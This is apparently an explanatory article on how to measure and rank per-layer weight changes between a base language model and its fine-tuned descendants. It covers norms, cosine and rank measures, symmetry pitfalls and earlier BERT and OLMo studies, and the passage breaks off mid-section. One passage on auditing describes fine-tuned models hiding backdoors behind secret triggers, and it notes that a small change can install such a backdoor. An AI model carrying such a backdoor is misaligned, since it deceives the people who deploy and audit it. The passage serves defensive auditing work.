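# Which layers of a language model change most between related checkpoints, and what this shows about their roles

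## What does it mean to compare the weights of two related models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. What it has learned is stored in its weights, typically billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps. To make a chat assistant or a model that is good at mathematics, developers usually take a base model, already trained on trillions of words, and train it further. The new model normally has the same architecture as the base model, and each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. Anyone with both checkpoints (a checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights) can therefore subtract one from the other to see how much each weight changed.

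Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similarly built layers. Researchers add up how much the weights in each layer changed between the two models, plot the totals against depth and rank the layers. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text. Researchers hope to infer from it that the layer that changed most does the new job, but that inference needs evidence beyond the size of the change.

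### What a layer contains

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process as a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The embedding and the output head are outside the layers, so a ranking of layers does not cover them.

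Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token to another, and it has four weight matrices. Three of them map a token's vector x to a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value W_V x. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after a normalising step, determines how much of the second token's value the first token receives. The fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the weighted sum of these values back into the residual stream. The query and key matrices therefore determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is passed on. A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

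The second part, the MLP, works on each token separately. In most recent models it has three matrices. The up projection expands the token's vector into a longer list of hidden values, the gate projection produces a second list of the same length that scales the first entry by entry, and the down projection shrinks the product back to the original width. The MLP computes W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where σ is a smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each position in the longer list is a hidden neuron. The layer also has normalisation weights, which rescale the vectors passing through it, but they number only in the thousands.

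*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with its data and intermediate checkpoints. The 7-billion-weight version has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each of its attention matrices holds nearly 17 million weights. The 32-billion version has 64 layers. Some newer models are built differently. The one in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) also has Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, and "shared experts", which are MLPs that every token passes through. Attention accounted for only 6% of the total squared change in that model after fine-tuning.

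### How one checkpoint descends from another

Olmo 3 has a typical line of descent. The 7B base model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 billion that included long documents. To make the reasoning version, the team first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Next came preference training on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic checker scores them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes the dominant method for this stage, in which the model produces a group of answers to each prompt and training favours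 those that score above the group's average.

Each stage starts from the final weights of the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the starting point of every stage for a smaller relative, OLMo 2 1B, and each follows directly from the last, from pretraining to the second round of reinforcement learning. Model families can also branch and merge. The Olmo team trained one set of models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. For the 32B reasoning model, they ran SFT at two different learning rates and averaged the resulting weights, so the difference across that stage does not come from a single training run.

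Descendant models also often come from continued pretraining or LoRA. Continued pretraining trains the model further on large amounts of raw text from one domain. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model built on Qwen2.5, began this way. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory. It leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product sBA is added to W. Because B and A are thin, they can change W in only a small number of directions.

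In all these cases an optimiser changes the weights. At every step it computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Adam, the standard optimiser, also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, and they put the typical movement at no more than roughly the learning rate, a number the developer chooses.

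The learning rate limits how far a model's weights can move. Ettinger and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining the 7B model, 0.00005 in supervised fine-tuning and 0.00000008 in preference training. Preference training covered 150,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,200 steps. If each step moves a weight by at most the learning rate, no weight could have moved by more than about 0.0001, even if every step had pushed it the same way. A small weight difference after preference training is therefore partly a result of the training settings, whatever the model learned.

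### Why subtraction needs a common ancestor

The weight difference, written ΔW, is the descendant's weights minus the base model's, entry by entry. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called the difference for a whole model a "task vector" and showed that it can be used to change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting difference from the original model's weights. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

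Saved weights do not always preserve everything that training changed. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* compared the change in the released weights with the update that LoRA learned. In a release with 16-bit numbers, the shared experts accounted for 43% of the change. In a second release, which stored those experts in 4 bits, their weights did not change at all because the update was too small to reach the next value the format can represent.

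A more basic condition is that the two models share an ancestor. If we swap hidden neurons 5 and 900 in an MLP, exchanging the matching rows of the gate and up projections and the matching columns of the down projection, many entries of the three matrices change, but the output stays the same because the layer still sums the same values. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) traces this observation to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with 8,960 hidden neurons, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 8,960 factorial equivalent orderings, and training from a random start settles on one of them more or less by chance. In two models trained from separate random starts, the entries at (5, 12) therefore don't correspond to each other, and their difference has no meaning.

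Like neurons, attention heads can be reordered without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could also rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave the same. To align two independently trained transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) estimates a rotation of the residual stream, a reordering of each layer's neurons and a matching of attention heads. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly aligns small classifiers trained from different random seeds. These alignments are estimates, and any error in them will look like a difference in weights.

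A model trained further from a base model inherits the order of its neurons, so the two models' weights can be compared position by position. There is evidence from image models that this shared order lasts through training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close to one another, and closer than models trained from random starts.

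Some related models are much closer than others, though. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned descendants using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of weights that point the same way and about 0 for two that have nothing in common. Every pair averaged above 0.99. The similarity was between 0.52 and 0.75 for the Coder and Math descendants of Qwen2.5, which had gone through continued pretraining. Wang calls Qwen2.5-Coder "independently trained" in the abstract but traces it to the Qwen2.5 base in the body of the paper. The measured similarity is more consistent with a shared base, since merely shuffling a layer's neurons brings the similarity of its MLP matrices close to zero. Subtracting the weights still makes sense for these models, but the change it describes is much larger.

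### Changed weights and changed activations

A model's activations are the values it computes while processing a particular text. Researchers can also compare two models by their activations, running both on the same inputs and finding the depth at which their residual streams diverge. This is representational change, and it is easy to confuse with weight change because researchers plot both against layer number.

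Write F_W(x) for what a layer with weights W adds to the stream when it receives x. If the descendant's layer has weights W′ and receives x′, the difference in what the two layers add splits into two terms:

F_W′(x′) − F_W(x) = [F_W′(x′) − F_W′(x)] + [F_W′(x) − F_W(x)]

The first bracket comes from the altered input and the second from the layer's own altered weights. If training changed layer 3 but left layer 20 untouched, the second bracket at layer 20 is zero, but that layer's activations can still shift a great deal. Conversely, a large ΔW may have little effect on ordinary text. For a single matrix the second bracket is ΔW x, which is zero when ΔW acts only on directions that x never takes. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore measures the two quantities separately and tests how closely they track each other.

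In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested how much the effect of late layers depends on the output of earlier ones. Zhou split five base models and their instruction-tuned versions at roughly 60% of their depth, then ran all four combinations of early and late layers for each pair. At the first word where the two models disagreed, Zhou measured how far the logit of the tuned model's preferred token exceeded that of the base model's. Switching from the base model's late layers to the tuned model's raised this margin by 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. Over two thirds of the late layers' apparent effect therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers.

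OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, does not follow this pattern. Its late layers did about as well on the base model's early state (3.43 logits) as on OpenMath2's own (3.28). The overall size of the update also doesn't determine how much the late layers depend on earlier ones. In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models to give identical answers, but one model in each pair received its formatting instructions in plain English and the other in made-up codes. The updates were nearly equal in size, yet on Qwen3-4B the late layers' dependence on earlier ones was 5.56 logits greater with the codes.

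### From "moved far" to "holds what was learned"

Some papers infer what fine-tuning changed in a model's behavior or knowledge from where its weights changed most. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) takes a transformer that had learned to model orbits and fine-tunes it on a narrower task. Relative change, the size of ΔW divided by the size of the original weights, stayed below 0.02 in the first five layers and exceeded 0.10 in the deeper ones. The paper concludes from this that training was overwriting the model's "high-level physics engine". *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to matrices. It compares language models fine-tuned with and without written explanations, finds the largest differences in the query projections, and suggests that explanations mainly affect which tokens the model attends to.

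Both readings may be correct, but the measurements alone cannot establish them, because they give the size of a change but not its direction. Ilharco and colleagues ran a useful control on image classifiers. Subtracting a task vector cut the average accuracy of their largest model on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Subtracting a random vector with the same size in every layer, and therefore the same depth profile, left it at 60.9%. Training does not move weights at random, so a profile might still be informative about the changes that training makes, but experiments are needed to show whether it is.

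If the inference held, it would be useful in practice. Fine-tuning every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, and developers could use a reliable ranking to choose which layers to train. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) computes the weight changes in each layer with the stated aim of finding the layers most critical to the gains from SFT. People who merge models could also benefit, because if a few layers held the new skill, they could move only those. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) applies the weight difference from one version of a model to another instead of repeating the fine-tuning, and finds that this works best when the two versions lie close together.

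Auditors, who perhaps have the most at stake, may receive a fine-tuned model and its base with no account of the training data, and have to find out whether the model hides a behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger. Comparing such pairs is called model diffing, and the methods differ in what they compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on one technique that extracts the strongest directions from each layer's weight difference and another that averages differences in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the output logits, while *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the weight change and asks it for a verdict on whether there is a backdoor. An auditor can inspect weights without having to guess the trigger. But an auditor who searched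 only the layers that changed most would be assuming that the size of a layer's change indicates its role, and could miss a backdoor that took very little change to install.

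## How is the change in each layer measured?

To rank a model's layers by how much they changed, a researcher reduces a few hundred matrices to one number per layer. This requires one formula for the size of a change and another for combining the modules in a layer. Published papers use different formulas, so two researchers comparing the same pair of checkpoints can disagree about which layers changed most.

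### From two checkpoints to a ranking

1. Match the tensors. Each checkpoint stores its weights in arrays, or tensors, with names such as "layer 12, key projection". Pair the tensors that have the same name and shape in both models.
2. Convert both copies to float32, a 32-bit number format.
3. Subtract the base model's tensor from the descendant's to get ΔW.
4. Reduce each module's ΔW to a single number.
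5. Combine the numbers for all the modules in a layer into a layer score.
6. Sort the layers by score.

Matching weights by name usually works smoothly for official releases. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of the weight changes behind medical language models, found 884 shared names in one pair of models and 319 matching weight matrices among them, with no failures. But matching names don't prove a common ancestor. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) checked the cosine similarity of each pair before subtracting. The similarity between the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model and the main release of its base model was 0.00 over all 112 matrices. The SFT model instead matched a mid-training checkpoint on a separate branch, with a cosine of 0.995. The mistake would have been easy to miss without this check, because the difference between the two unrelated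 models looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its stable rank, a measure of concentration explained below, was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update.

The conversion to float32 matters because most released checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. A norm adds up millions of terms, but a running total of equal terms in bfloat16 stops growing after 256 of them because each new term is then too small to change the rounded sum. Conversion cannot restore changes that rounding erased when the developer saved the model.

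### Embeddings, normalisation weights and LoRA

The embedding and the output head are best reported separately or, as Altaf does, left out. Many smaller models use a single "tied" matrix for both, which should be counted only once, although some checkpoints list it under two names. Tying also affects how the matrix changes in training, because the output head scores every possible token at every step and so every row gets a gradient. In an untied embedding, the rows for tokens that never occur in the training text get none. If the developer added new tokens for a chat format, their rows have no counterpart in the base model and have to be dropped. Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026) faced a larger version of this problem in *LENS*, where they replaced the normalisation and part of the attention in several transformers and retrained them. They compared only the weights that both versions had.

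A layer has so few normalisation weights that they hardly affect its total change. But in a score that averages over modules, a normalisation vector with a few thousand weights counts as much as a down projection with tens of millions. Reporting the normalisation weights separately avoids this problem.

A LoRA release often contains only the thin matrices B and A, with their rank r and a scaling constant α. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, rebuild the update as ΔW = BA·α/r before measuring it. They used r = 8 and α = 16, so omitting α/r would have halved every measured change. The separate norms of B and A are poor measures of the change, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product the same. In their main LoRA runs, they trained only the attention matrices, so the MLP's ΔW was zero. Comparing modules in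 such a model would partly show which ones the developer chose to train.

Rounding can also distort a LoRA update when the developer merges it into the saved weights. In the 16-bit release described in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, the saved change had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the update that training produced.

### How large is the change?

The most common measure is the Frobenius norm, which treats a matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its length:

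‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σ ΔW_ij²)

The Frobenius norm of the difference between two checkpoints' weights gives the total distance a matrix moved, so it depends on how many entries the matrix has. If every entry in two matrices moves by the same amount and one matrix has four times as many entries, the norm of its change is twice as large. *NormTune* (2026) adds up absolute changes instead of squares. That sum grows in proportion to the number of entries, so it favours large matrices even more.

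Dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the root mean square (RMS) change, a typical change per entry. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) uses this measure. The RMS change allows a fair comparison between matrices of different shapes but doesn't account for how large the weights were originally. A change of 0.0001 is 0.2% of a weight of 0.05 but 10% of a weight of 0.001.

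Relative change divides the norm of the difference by the norm of the original matrix, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F. A value of 1 means that the difference is as large as the original matrix, which Liu and colleagues found in the final MLP of a small image model after they had rebuilt and retrained it. But a layer can rank high merely because its original weights were small. Weight norms also tend to grow with depth, as Wang notes for Gemma-2-2B, so the same raw change in every layer gives a smaller relative change in the later ones.

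"Relative change" is sometimes calculated separately for each weight, by dividing its change by its original value. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, plot the distribution of these ratios, cutting it off at −1 and 1. *TopoTuner* (2026) averages their absolute values. After full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on school mathematics problems, the average was 12.57%, although only 14.63% of the weights had moved by more than a millionth. Weights close to zero probably account for much of that average. If weights w are spread smoothly around zero, the average of 1/|w| has no finite limit, so a few tiny weights can dominate the result, which doesn't happen with a ratio of norms.

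None of these measures records the direction of a change, which can greatly affect a model's performance. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled so that each matrix changed by the same Frobenius norm as in the real post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%, whereas the instruct model produced by the real update scored 64.5%. Random changes did much less harm to the image classifiers of Ilharco and colleagues, so the damage must also depend on the model and on the size of the update.

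### A worked example

Suppose that three matrices in one layer have the shapes used in Llama-3.1-8B and changed as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Matrix | Shape | RMS weight | RMS change | Frobenius norm of ΔW | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down projection | 4096 × 14336 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.77 | 0.005 |
| Key projection | 1024 × 4096 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.41 | 0.004 |
| Output projection | 4096 × 4096 | 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.61 | 0.015 |

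The down projection has 58.7 million entries, and the square root of that is about 7,663. Multiplying this by the RMS change of 0.0001 gives a Frobenius norm of 0.77 for the change. The relative change is the RMS change divided by the RMS weight, which is 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005.

The down projection changed most by Frobenius norm, the key projection by RMS change, and the output projection by relative change. The down projection ranks first by Frobenius norm because of its size. Its entries moved half as far as those of the key projection, but it has 14 times as many. The output projection ranks first by relative change because its original weights were small.

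The measures disagree less when a researcher compares only one type of module across layers. Key projections, for example, usually have the same shape in every layer, so ranking them by Frobenius norm or by RMS change gives the same order, and only relative change can give a different one. Differences in shape become a problem when a researcher compares different types of module or adds their changes together.

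### Cosine similarity and thresholds

Cosine similarity compares the old and new weights directly:

c = ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖_F ‖W′‖_F)

Here ⟨W, W′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Multiplying every weight in a matrix by 1.1 leaves the cosine at exactly 1, although the relative change is 0.1. Wang reports both measures partly for this reason. They are closely connected. If ρ is the norm of the new matrix divided by that of the old one, then

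(relative change)² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

When training leaves the norm about the same, 1 − c is roughly half the square of the relative change. The cosines in the worked example would be about 0.99999 for the down and key projections and 0.9999 for the output projection. All of them round to 1.000 at three decimal places, even though one matrix changed almost four times as much as another. Papers that rank layers by cosine should report 1 − c, or many more digits.

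Researchers also take the cosine between two weight differences to see whether two training runs changed a layer's weights in the same direction. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) does this for two updates to a chess-reasoning model and finds an average cosine of only 0.052 over the first 27 layers. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the updates, so this low value isn't evidence of a large change.

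Another approach is to count how many rows of each matrix change by more than a threshold. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics and on several languages. They averaged the absolute change in each row and plotted the percentage of rows above the threshold, which let them compare matrices of different shapes. They set the threshold at 0.000019 for a Japanese model and 0.00001 for a mathematics model, so the same shade in the two plots stands for different amounts of change. The count also ignores how far each row is from the threshold. If the changes in the worked example were spread evenly over the rows, every row would exceed 0.000019 and all three matrices would be plotted at 100%. A blank area in such a plot shows only that the rows stayed below the threshold,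 so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the MLP matrices of the models fine-tuned on languages don't change at all until the last few layers.

### Is the change concentrated in a few directions?

Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. These values are written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input vector.

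Two changes with the same Frobenius norm can have very different spectral norms. In the worked example, the change to the output projection has a Frobenius norm of 0.61. If that change were random noise spread over all 4,096 directions, its spectral norm would be about 0.019. If it lay entirely in one direction, its spectral norm would also be 0.61, or 32 times larger, and it would have a much stronger effect on an input along that direction. But the spectral norm measures only the strongest direction, which held just 4.2% of the squared change when Altaf applied SFT to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

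Rank measures estimate how many directions a change uses. Stable rank is ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁². Altaf calculates effective rank by dividing each singular value by their sum to get shares q_i, then computing exp(−Σ q_i log q_i). *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports an "effective rank", but for activations and with shares of the squared singular values. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, Altaf's formula gives about 88, the version with squared values gives about 20, and the stable rank is about 2.

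Altaf shows that a rank measurement can easily mislead without a baseline. In the SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effective rank averaged 82% of the maximum, which suggests a diffuse change. Random noise of the same shape scored 93%, so the update looked only slightly more concentrated than noise. The stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum for the update and 43.6% for noise, a much wider gap. Both results are correct. They differ because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and stable rank gives most weight to the strong ones.

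None of the rank measures depends on the size of a change, so a tiny change can have the same rank as a huge one. Ordering layers by the rank of their changes may therefore give an order largely unrelated to ordering them by size. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* plots RMS change and stable rank for each layer of several models, and the two follow different patterns.

### Large distances between identical models

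Reordering neurons or attention heads changes a model's weights but not its output, so every distance measure described so far depends on their arbitrary order. When Wang shuffled the hidden neurons in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the layer's output changed by less than 0.00001, but the average cosine similarity between its MLP matrices and those of the instruct model fell from about 1.00 to 0.002.

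Wang also reordered the attention heads in one layer of each of three models, keeping each head's slices of the four matrices together, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. The cosine similarity of the attention matrices dropped from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

Wang's other control tests a change that is harder to spot in practice. Each normalisation weight multiplies one entry of the vector that enters the attention matrices. Multiplying that weight by a number and dividing the matching column of the query, key and value matrices by the same number leaves the result exactly unchanged. Wang chose random factors between 0.5 and 2 and got the following averages over the attention matrices.

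| Layer | Cosine before | Cosine after | Relative change before | Relative change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 14 | 0.9999 | 0.967 | 0.0037 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 | 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.0050 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.9994 | 0.943 | 0.0207 | 0.153 |

The cosine stays fairly high, but relative change grows by a factor of 7 to 23. The rescaling had no effect on what these layers compute, so a reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that training had altered them heavily.

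Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons, so the controls matter more when someone has processed a checkpoint after training. Some compression tools fold the normalisation weights into the next matrices before saving, which is a rescaling of this kind. A researcher can remove this ambiguity by folding the weights in both models before subtracting, but others would remain. In the MLP, for example, doubling a neuron's row in the up projection and halving its column in the down projection also leaves the output unchanged.

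### Combining modules into a layer score

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, pool all the weights in a layer before dividing:

D = √(Σ_k ‖ΔW_k‖_F²) / √(Σ_k ‖W_k‖_F²)

where k runs over the modules. This amounts to treating the layer as one long vector, so a large module counts for more than a small one. Wang instead computes the relative change of each module and takes the plain average. Gemma-2-2B has eleven modules per layer on Wang's count, and four of them are normalisation vectors, which therefore make up 36% of the average. *The Weight of Silence* adds up the Frobenius norms of the seven attention and MLP matrices without dividing by anything. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* takes the root of the summed squares, but only over the four attention matrices.

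Comparing the layer in the worked example (A) with a second invented layer (B) shows how much this can matter. B's original weights have the same sizes as A's, and its key projection changed by the same amount. B's down projection changed by 0.00014 per entry, which is more than A's, and its output projection changed by 0.00007 per entry, which is less than A's.

| Layer score | Layer A | Layer B | Ranked first |
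|---|---|---|---|
| Root of summed squares, all modules | 1.06 | 1.18 | B |
| Pooled relative change | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | B |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 1.79 | 1.77 | A |
| Average relative change | 0.008 | 0.006 | A |
| Largest relative change | 0.015 | 0.007 | A |
| Root of summed squares, attention only | 0.74 | 0.50 | A |

Even the choice between adding norms and adding their squares reverses the order, because squaring gives extra weight to B's down projection.

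An average can hide one module that changed a great deal, so Wang also looked at the module with the largest relative change in each layer. This maximum was typically 1.5 times the average for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.2-1B, and twice the average for Qwen2.5-3B, so the averages for those models did not hide extreme outliers. The choice of rule did affect the results for Gemma-2-2B, where Wang was looking for layers of the instruct model that could be replaced with the base model's. Requiring an average cosine of at least 0.999 qualified 12 of the 26 layers. Requiring every module to have a cosine of at least 0.998 would have qualified 14. Using the highest cosine in each layer would have qualified all 26, because every layer had at least one module that had barely changed.

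Scores that cover only attention leave out most of the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention has about 19% of the matrix weights in each layer, and the MLP has the rest. The attention-only score in the table ranks A far ahead of B because it omits the down projection, the one matrix that changed more in B. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a J-shaped profile for OLMo2-13B, rising towards the last layer, but its score also covers only attention. The MLP may follow the same curve, but the score doesn't measure it.

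The MLP can account for most of the change because it holds most of the weights, so its large share doesn't show that it learned more. For one model in *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, the MLP supplied 87.8% of the squared change in the attention and MLP matrices, but it also held 87.4% of their weights. A typical MLP entry therefore moved only about 2% further than a typical attention entry. The paper also found the clearest peaks of relative change in attention. It treats the MLP's large share as a reason to test the MLP first, not as evidence that the MLP alone carries the behaviour.

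### What a ranking should report

Many choices affect the order of the layers, so a ranking is reproducible only if its authors state them. They should give the exact revision of each checkpoint, as the OLMo 2 mix-up shows, along with the number format of the saved weights and any merging or folding. They should also give the modules included, the formula for the layer score, and any processing applied to the scores. For example, Lee and colleagues left out the final layer and averaged each remaining layer with its neighbours before looking for the peak in each profile of relative change. They describe both steps, either of which can move a peak.

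The formula needs to be stated even when the measure has a familiar name. Wang reports a cosine of 0.70 and a relative change of 0.36 between Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and its base model, and a cosine of 0.64 and a relative change of 0.83 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If training left the norms about the same, those cosines imply relative changes of about 0.77 and 0.85, so the reported change for the smaller model is less than half the expected value. Averaging over modules complicates the comparison, but a likely explanation is that the 0.36 comes from a second formula. Wang's rescaling and head-shuffling controls use a "symmetric" ratio, whose values fit a formula that divides by the sum of the two norms, giving a result about half as large.

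Authors should also publish the scores themselves, because the gaps between layers are often tiny. In *The Weight of Silence*, layers 22 to 25 have scores of 0.0992, 0.0999, 0.0994 and 0.0985 for one of the two updates, so layer 23 ranks first of the four by only half a percent. Researchers who do the training themselves can check whether such an order holds by repeating it with a different random seed and data sample, as Altaf did for most runs.

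The most useful thing to release is a table with one row per matrix, which comes to 224 rows for a model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each. If each row lists the matrix's shape, the norms of W, W′ and ΔW, and the largest singular value of ΔW, a reader can calculate the RMS change, relative change, cosine and stable rank, then combine the modules by any of the rules in the table above.

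## Which layers change most when a base model is trained further?

The common view that late layers change most goes back to research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. To use it, researchers attached a small output layer for a particular task, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples. The standard version has only 12 layers, so researchers could easily inspect each one. But most early studies compared BERT's activations before and after fine-tuning. The few that measured its weights had less clear results, as have recent studies of larger models.

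### What the early BERT studies measured

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they calculated the cosine similarity between attention maps from before and after fine-tuning. An attention map shows how much each token draws on every other token. The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks. Fine-tuning raised scores by 35.9 points on average, and they concluded that the last two layers hold the task-specific features behind this gain. But they had trained all 12 layers, so the gain could have come from any of them.

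Attention maps are activations, but researchers also call their entries "attention weights". This may be why *The heads hypothesis* (2021) cites the study as showing that "the weights in the final layers change a lot during fine-tuning".

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared the vectors each layer produces before and after fine-tuning. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated how similar each pair was in the base model and in the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means a layer arranges the tokens the same way in both models. After training on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84. A question-answering model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. A third model, trained to mark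 the grammatical links between words, diverged from layer 4 or 5. The late layers changed most in all three models, but where the change began depended on the task.

These curves are weak evidence of how much each layer's weights changed, because a layer's activations also change when its input from earlier layers changes. Even if training altered all 12 layers equally, the activations would probably diverge more with depth, because each layer's change would add to the changes from earlier layers.

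Merchant and colleagues also froze the weights of the first layers at their original values and trained the rest, repeating this with more and more layers frozen. Accuracy on MNLI held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. Performance on question answering got clearly worse once three or fewer layers were free to change, and performance on the grammar task declined sooner.

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, had already run this kind of test on more tasks, starting from the result of Kovaleva and colleagues. Freezing the first nine layers of BERT lowered accuracy on MNLI only from 84.2% to 82.0%, but it lowered the score on a test of grammatical judgement from 58.3 to 47.5, and they set that task aside as an outlier. On the other tasks, training three to five of the 12 layers was enough to reach 90% of the full model's quality. In the 24-layer versions of BERT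 and its successor RoBERTa, six or seven were enough.

So the last few layers can learn most of these tasks on their own. But Lee, Tang and Lin always froze layers from the input end, so their results don't show whether other layers could have learned the tasks too. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) provide some evidence that they could. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, they froze the last two layers of BERT and trained the others on a paraphrase task. The score fell from 89.4 to 88.8, which is less than the typical variation between runs. A model that always answered "yes" scored 81.2. At least one task from the earlier study can therefore be learned without changing the two layers whose attention maps changed most in that study.

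*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) described the tendency of later layers to change most during fine-tuning as already known. The paper, which also studied activations, added that even these layers change only slightly, because groups of examples with the same label keep roughly the same positions relative to each other.

### The first measurements of weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang also subtracted the weights. For each matrix in BERT, they added up the absolute changes and calculated the angle between the old and new weights. The two measures ranked the layers in opposite orders, with later layers showing larger total changes but smaller angles. This can happen if the later layers had larger weights to begin with, since a change of the same size then produces a smaller angle.

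The changes were small on either measure. The fine-tuned models' angular distance from the base model was between 0.001 and 0.027, on a scale where two unrelated matrices are 0.5 apart. In every layer, the query and key projections changed considerably less than the value and output projections. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention maps, which each layer computes from its queries and keys. The large changes in the late maps may therefore come more from altered input from earlier layers than from the late layers' own weights.

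*SPDF* (Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports similar measurements on two models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, that generate text from left to right like current chatbots. After fine-tuning on a task that turns tables of data into sentences, almost every module in every layer had a cosine similarity close to 1 with its original, and the larger model had changed less. Thangarasa and colleagues also pretrained versions with 75% of the weights held at zero, then let those weights grow during fine-tuning. These versions changed more, mainly in the attention output projection and the last matrix of the MLP. The extra change in those two modules occurred at all depths and was not concentrated in the last layers.

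### A rising profile in OLMo 2

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides the clearest recent evidence that late layers' weights change most. It measures the change in each layer of OLMo 2 models after fine-tuning on "a distinct downstream train dataset". In the 40-layer 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint, and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer.

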